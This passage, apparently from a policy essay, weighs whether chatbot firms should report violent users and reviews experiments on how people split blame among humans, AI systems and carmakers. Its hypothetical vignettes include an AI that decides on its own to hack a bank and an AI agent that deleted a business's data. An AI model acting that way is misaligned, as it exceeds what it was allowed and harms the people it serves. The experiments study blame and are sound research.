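That means a chance above about 0.2 per cent. The unreviewed alarms at the low threshold fall below this, and the other three rows are above it. A company that cares only about this comparison would choose the low threshold with review, because it finds 24 more planners than the high threshold with review. But that choice would also send the police to 950 more innocent people, many of whom would consider that a serious wrong even if the comparison favours it.

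The reviewers' figures probably understate the errors. A tired reviewer may make the same mistakes as the detector, such as treating a novelist's murder scene as a threat or dismissing a real plan presented as fiction. Some harm to innocent users also depends on where they live. In a country that jails dissidents, a report to the police could endanger the user more than anyone else, so it would not be sensible for a company to apply one rule everywhere.

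A chatbot can ask a question, refuse a request or show a helpline number at a far lower threshold, because these responses take only a few seconds of an innocent user's time. A company can also stop a banned user from signing up again, which doesn't require it to judge whether that person will attack anyone.

### People who stop confiding

The calculation so far assumes that reporting doesn't change what users type. Justice Clark doubted this assumption about patients, and it is doubtful for chatbot users too. Suppose conversations with chatbots talk 200 people a year out of violence before they begin to plan it. If fear of the police keeps one in ten of them away, 20 more people attack somebody. Reporting the 72 planners prevents 36 attacks if the police succeed half the time, so the policy still prevents more attacks than it causes. If a quarter stay away, the policy causes 50 attacks,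 which is more than it prevents.

Nobody knows the real figures, but in a study of therapists, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule and found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may hide violent thoughts when therapists must report them, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, so one study is not enough to condemn the duty, but it does show that the loss of candour could be large enough to matter.

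Chatbot users may react less than patients, because many never read a policy, whereas a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality in person. Or they may react more, because changing chatbots is easier than changing therapists. Van Rootselaar's use of Grok suggests that the most determined users will move to whichever service monitors them least, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every large company.

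Self-harm is a different problem because it is much more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. The same hypothetical detector would find 1.35 million of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others, so 93 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The usual response, a referral to a crisis line, is also far less intrusive than a police visit.

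### What statutes and companies require

Legislators have started with self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. To offer one, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025, a year before it restricted companion chatbots for children.

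Neither law requires a company to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else. American federal law allows, but does not require, many online services to disclose a user's messages to the authorities when the services believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those that already have, but it does not require companies to search for such information. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, because the category was written for companies that store what users post. If it does, OpenAI's duty in a European equivalent of the Tumbler Ridge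 case would depend on what its reviewers suspected, with no need to compare them to therapists.

Canadian federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within weeks of the shooting. The company wrote to them that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, because a user can be dangerous without stating a target, a method and a date. It added that it would report the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. In April it announced that it had also improved how it escalates potential threats and detects people who return after a ban, the two processes whose weaknesses mattered most in this case.

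Since August 2025, OpenAI's published policy has been to send conversations about harming others to trained reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. When it published the policy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Google's general policy on user data allows it to give information to a government agency to prevent death or serious injury, for example in a school shooting. Anthropic uses a classifier to look for signs of suicide risk and, if it finds them, shows the user a banner with sources of help.

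These policies describe what companies may do, and a company can change them whenever it likes. They also create a legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that staff who ignored their own referral policy were careless. A company that promises less is less exposed to that argument. California removed a similar risk for therapists by statute. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty and owes no damages. A statute for chatbots could offer the same protection to companies that use trained people to review serious threats and report those that meet a published threshold.

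## Whom people blame when several parties could have prevented the harm

In American courts, jurors often decide who was at fault and by how much, so their instincts about blame can determine who pays. Psychologists study those instincts by describing an accident to volunteers and asking whom they blame. Such experiments can test whether people blame a party more for having had the last chance to prevent a harm, and whether they judge a machine in that position the same way they would judge a person.

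### How people arrive at blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the "path model of blame" in 2014, in which people assign blame by answering a series of questions. They first ask whether a party caused the harm, and then whether it did so intentionally. If so, blame depends on the party's reasons. If not, blame depends on whether the party was obliged to prevent the harm and able to do so.

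A driver who runs over the pedestrian while she is looking at her phone injures her unintentionally, but he had an obligation to avoid her. The model predicts heavy blame if he could have stopped but was reading a text message, and much less if even an attentive driver could not have stopped in time.

Having the last chance to prevent harm affects blame only through the model's factors, which don't include timing. It mainly affects capacity, since the last actor can still do something when nobody else can.

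Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about these factors for the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, and then divided the fault among them. The model predicted fairly well which party would get more of the fault, but it predicted the size of the shares poorly. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the remaining factors received at least as much fault as the other 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. When jurors gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

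### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described a car with two drivers to American volunteers. The main driver operates the car, and the second monitors the first and is supposed to correct mistakes. Either can be a person or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, the machine drives and the human supervises, while Toyota's Guardian reverses the roles.

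In the most relevant version, the "missed intervention", the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve into the next lane, where nobody would have died. The car kills the pedestrian. Both drivers make a mistake, but the second has the last chance to prevent the death. Volunteers rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death.

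The researchers ran five studies. The first compared all four combinations of human and machine drivers. The second compared cars whose control was shared between human and machine with ordinary and fully automated cars. The third posed a dilemma in which swerving would kill one pedestrian instead of five, and the fourth presented the crash as a news report. The researchers recruited participants for these four studies through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The fifth study repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample.

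The table gives the estimated change in a driver's rating, in points, after a missed intervention. The second and third studies had 779 and 973 volunteers, but the table includes only those who read about a car shared by a human and a machine.

| Study | Volunteers | Being human, not a machine | Being the last driver, not the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four combinations | 786 | +16.9 | −1.8 |
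| 2. Shared and sole control | 382 | +17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3. Dilemma | 389 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| 4. News report | 375 | +10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5. National sample | 2,000 | +2.6 | +1.4 |

In four of the studies, being last raised or lowered ratings by less than 2 points. In the other, it lowered them by almost 7. The estimates in the fourth and fifth studies could easily be due to chance. If ordinary people shared the intuition behind the last clear chance rule, the last column should show large positive numbers.

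People blamed humans more in every study, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. The fourth and fifth studies had the same set-up, yet the difference was 10.7 points among online workers and 2.6 among the general public. The direction of the effect is therefore reliable, but the effect may be too small to matter much outside the online samples.

The first two studies also show that people blame the machine less when a human is involved. In the second, the machine failed to avoid the pedestrian in every case, but its blame score was 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it and 48.5 when it was the backup for a human driver. It therefore received the least blame when it was the last safeguard, whereas a special duty for the last actor would suggest the opposite.

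The design does not fully isolate timing, because the second driver also has a different job. People may feel that driving carries a stronger obligation than supervising, which could cancel out any extra blame for having the later chance to prevent the harm. A cleaner experiment would give both drivers the same job and change only who could act last.

Being the only driver to make a mistake affected ratings far more than timing or being human did. In another version of the story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered the car into the pedestrian. Making this mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating in the first study and 58 in the second, and it made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine.

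Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers erred, and suggested that federal safety rules might be necessary. Their results fit the treatment of Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver who is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. They fit *Benavides v. Tesla* less well, because that jury punished Tesla heavily even though it put most of the fault on the driver. The verdict suggests that jurors who hear a full trial about a company's design choices may be harsher on it than volunteers who read a short scenario, though a single verdict cannot refute five studies.

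### Blame without control

According to the path model, a driver who cannot take over in time should receive less blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that people still held the driver mostly responsible, even when they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. People apparently notice the driver's reduced capacity but give it less weight than the model predicts.

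People assign some responsibility even to those who had no control. Across seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held the occupant of a fully driverless car more responsible for a crash than a taxi passenger. The level of blame may still be low. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen and colleagues (2020) asked 396 people about five parties. Respondents placed little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government.

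People can also hold a machine partly responsible when it only assists a human. In an experiment described in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people rated how responsible a human driver and the driver's AI assistant were for a crash. The human's rating was 143 points higher than the assistant's when the assistant was inactive, but only 68 points higher when it was active. When the drive ended safely with the assistant active, people held the two about equally responsible, so they seem more willing to share credit with a machine than blame.

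### Giving the order and carrying it out

Failing to stop a harm is different from being the last to act deliberately. Carro and Lagnado (2026) write in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that people usually see the later action in a chain of human actions as more of a cause, but that this preference almost disappears if the earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not.

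To find out whether the same holds for AI, researchers wrote several versions of a story in which someone loses money because of a bank hack. In some, a user instructs an AI system, which carries out the hack. In others, the AI system gives the instructions and the user carries out the hack. British and American volunteers rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| What happens | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever did the hacking |
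|---|---|---|
| A human asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| A human tells an AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| An AI asks a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |
| An AI tells a human to hack | 57 | 87 |

The hacker acts last in every row. When the hacker also chose the crime, people blamed the hacker more than the other party, whether the hacker was human or not. When the hacker was following an explicit order, people blamed the human more, whether the human was the hacker or the other party. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, because a person can refuse an order but people may doubt that a machine can. Porter and colleagues similarly argue that present AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise.

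Another experiment included a developer who had either ignored safety test results or never run any tests. Volunteers rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, despite its distance from the hack. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer and the AI about equally. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user as a cause but hardly changed those of the AI. Ordinary people seem quite willing to trace harm back to whoever designed the situation.

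### Judges, a jaywalker and a flash of light

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports an experiment in which 531 judges from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, almost all of them trial judges, considered a case in which a taxi hit a pedestrian. She was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home. The taxi did not brake because light reflected off a mirrored building had made the road look clear. Some judges read that the glare had misled a human driver, while others read that it had misled a self-driving car's sensors. The judges also read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

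The judges put an average of 52 per cent of the fault on the self-driving taxi and 43 per cent on the one with a human driver. The difference matters because in these states a victim who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. If the pedestrian lost $10,000, a judge who put 52 per cent of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, while one who put 43 per cent on it would award her nothing. 67 per cent of the judges assigned the self-driving taxi at least half of the fault, which would allow her to recover something, compared with 51 per cent for the taxi with a human driver.

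Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars, but also consider a more charitable explanation. A driver momentarily dazzled by glare has a familiar excuse, while a sensor's failure in glare may result from poor engineering or testing. A judge could reasonably find more fault in the second case.

Another 436 judges, including some from Canada, set damages for pain and suffering, and their awards are harder to defend. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, and the injury was the same whether the taxi was self-driving or had a human driver. The judges awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 for both, so the difference came mostly from unusually low and high awards. For example, 13 per cent of judges awarded nothing against the human-driven taxi, compared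 with 6 per cent against the self-driving one. The defendant's wealth cannot explain the difference, because the same company owned both taxis.

The human driver's name may also have affected how judges assigned fault in the first experiment. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers called the driver Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie. Judges put 39 per cent of the fault on Brad, 43 per cent on DeShawn and 47 per cent on Bonnie, compared with 52 per cent on the self-driving car. The differences in average fault among the three humans could be due to chance, but significantly more judges assigned at least half of the fault to Bonnie than to Brad. If a driver's name can affect the result, the extra fault assigned to the self-driving car may not reflect careful thought about engineering.

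### Crashes the machine did not start

People could also blame a machine for failing to prevent a crash that somebody else caused. The law professor Gary Marchant (2020) predicts that plaintiffs will commonly argue this, because in almost any crash they may be able to say that the automated car should have seen the danger and avoided it. He thinks manufacturers' total liability could therefore rise even as accidents fall. Suppose carmakers now pay for 20 of every 1,000 crashes. If automation prevented 800 of those crashes but carmakers had to pay for half of the remaining 200, they would pay for 100.

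*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found evidence that when a car is not at fault in a crash, people hold its maker more liable if the car is automated. Participants noticed an automated car more, which made them more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the crash or reduced the damage, and so to hold its maker liable. Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to showing last-clear-chance reasoning among ordinary people, who applied it more readily to automated cars.

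Earlier research found similar results. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving simulator study in which another car clearly caused the crash. People who drove manually blamed the other car, but those using an automated system blamed the system. They also discuss a study in which people found crashes involving a self-driving car less acceptable, even when a third party was responsible.

People may also blame a machine more than a human for doing nothing. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle and colleagues, 2015) described a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman or a repair robot could save them by switching the train to another track, where it would kill one person. People blamed the robot more than the human for not making the sacrifice, as Carro and Lagnado also note. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, which is roughly Philippa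 Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm. People seem to apply that distinction less to robots, perhaps because they expect a machine to calculate. The two experiments had only 316 participants in total, and a driverless car that can simply brake faces a much easier choice.

### Where the machine's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues studied who receives an AI system's share of the fault. They gave each mock juror two of four cases: a kidnapping scam using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. In the first phase, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

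In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Whether the jurors then gave the AI's share to the wrong party depends on who should have received it. Several jurors had first assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The first two rows below show possible ways to reallocate the AI's 15 per cent, and the other rows show what two of the jurors did.

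| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Every share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| First juror's answer | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Second juror's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The researchers use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of blame moves to the victim or the user. Measured against the first row, both jurors' verdicts show leakage. Measured against the second, only the second juror's does, because the first juror had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Ignoring very small differences, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) by the first standard, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) by the second. The second count leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI, so there were no other shares to scale up.

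Whether 27 or 73 per cent is more relevant therefore depends on who ought to answer for the AI. If the company should normally take the AI's share of the fault, 73 per cent is more relevant. But about a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the scam and weight-loss cases, which the researchers designed so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. Such a deployer might owe nothing in an ordinary negligence claim. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may be jurors reconsidering their first answers.

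Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would make up for only some of this leakage. Suppose the second juror's verdict applies to a loss of $100,000 and the user has no money. The victim would get $30,000 if each defendant paid only its own share, but could collect $75,000 from the deployer under the proposed rule. If the juror had moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, the victim could have collected $90,000 under that rule. The rule therefore recovers most of the missing money, but not the $15,000 that the juror effectively charged to the victim.

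In 23 of the 97 verdicts, only the victim's share grew in this way, and the proposal would not address those cases. A more direct remedy would be to tell jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's, much as employers are held responsible for their employees' share of fault. That would be a larger change in the law, because a deployer who had not been careless could then have to pay.

One objection to the proposal is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect from it. The third phase tested this by teaching jurors a rule about damages and showing them what their verdict would pay. Among jurors who learned a rule with a sharp cutoff, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror raised a deployer's fault from 10 per cent to exactly the 51 per cent needed to make it liable for everything, and explained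 the change by assuming something that was not in the case. For joint and several liability, the estimated shift was only 0.6 percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. These results are mildly reassuring, but the jurors never faced an injured person in court.

### Why the experiments disagree

Findings differ on whether people judge machines more harshly, largely because the studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car and had both make a mistake, so people could direct their blame at the human. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave the machine sole control and asked judges to compare it with a pedestrian. They suggest that people expect more of automated systems, and so blame the human when both fail and the system when it fails alone.

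People do not always blame a machine less when a human shares control of it. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes experiments by Peng Liu and Yong Du on cars that people supervise. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver, and they judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. In Awad and colleagues' missed-intervention cases, by contrast, participants judged two parties who had both failed.

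How the question is asked also affects how people assign blame. When people rate each party separately, they can give a driver and a car 70 each, and blame one without excusing the other. Judges and jurors must make the shares add up to 100 per cent, so giving the car more blame means giving someone else less. People can also separate blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

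Professional training seems to explain less, since the judges reacted to a machine in sole control much as lay people did in most comparable studies. Judges have to give written reasons more often than jurors do, and Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend written reasons as a way to expose indefensible biases. But they concede that this had no effect when they tested it in earlier research.

### From blame to responsibility

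These findings are poor evidence about who *ought* to be responsible, because people's judgements change with details that should not matter, such as whether the software is described as one system or two. In their final experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the hacking AI as a language model that planned the crime and a separate tool that carried it out. The user had still only asked for money, but the average blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28.

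The results weaken one defence of the last clear chance rule, that whoever had the later opportunity to prevent the harm is more to blame. If most people shared that intuition, the volunteers who read about two careless drivers should have blamed the second one considerably more, and they did not. Someone can still defend the rule on the ground that it encourages care.

Courts could also make jurors' reasoning easier to check by having the judge ask, before requesting percentages of fault, whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and realistically could have done so. If jurors said that a safety driver could not have stopped in time but still assigned her most of the fault, the judge could send them back to explain or reconsider.
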